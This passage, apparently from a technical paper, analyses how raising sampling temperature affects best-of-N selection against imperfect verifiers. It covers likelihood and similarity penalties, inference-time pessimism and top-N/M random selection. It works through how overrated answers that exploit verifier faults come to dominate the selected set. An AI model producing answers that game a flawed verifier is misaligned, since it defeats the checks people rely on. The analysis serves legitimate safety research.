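The closest evidence comes from larger pools at a fixed temperature. In the robot-control tests by Khattar and colleagues, recalibrating the weights on safety and task progress reversed the fall in safe completion on the hardest human-safety tasks. Safe completion rose from 80% to 86% as N increased from 30 to 75. Each figure comes from only 50 attempts, and recalibration did not help with every verifier fault.

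Judging from the rules themselves, the likelihood penalty would remove much of the variety that a higher τ adds. If a 200-token answer has an average log-probability per token of −1 instead of −0.5, its total log-probability is 100 nats lower, which lowers its reward by a full point at λ = 0.01. The similarity penalty might weaken at a higher τ, because all the candidates would be further apart and an odd one would stand out less.

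For inference-time pessimism, the effect of changing τ depends on ε√C, with both quantities measured on the new pool. If a higher τ raises the share of right answers from 1% to 4%, C falls from 100 to 25 and √C halves. The guarantee then improves unless ε at least doubles.

Caution would probably penalise more of the pool, including correct answers in an unusual form, if its predictor had been trained only on answers sampled at τ = 1. Training the predictor on answers sampled at higher temperatures would reduce that problem, but it could also reduce the penalty on strange text.

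If a higher τ produces more overrated answers, the variant that picks at random from the top N/M does nothing to offset the increase. Suppose that M = 4, that the overrated answers outscore all the others, and that their share of the pool rises from 5% to 15%. Their share of the selected answers then rises from 20% to 60%, however many candidates the developer draws.
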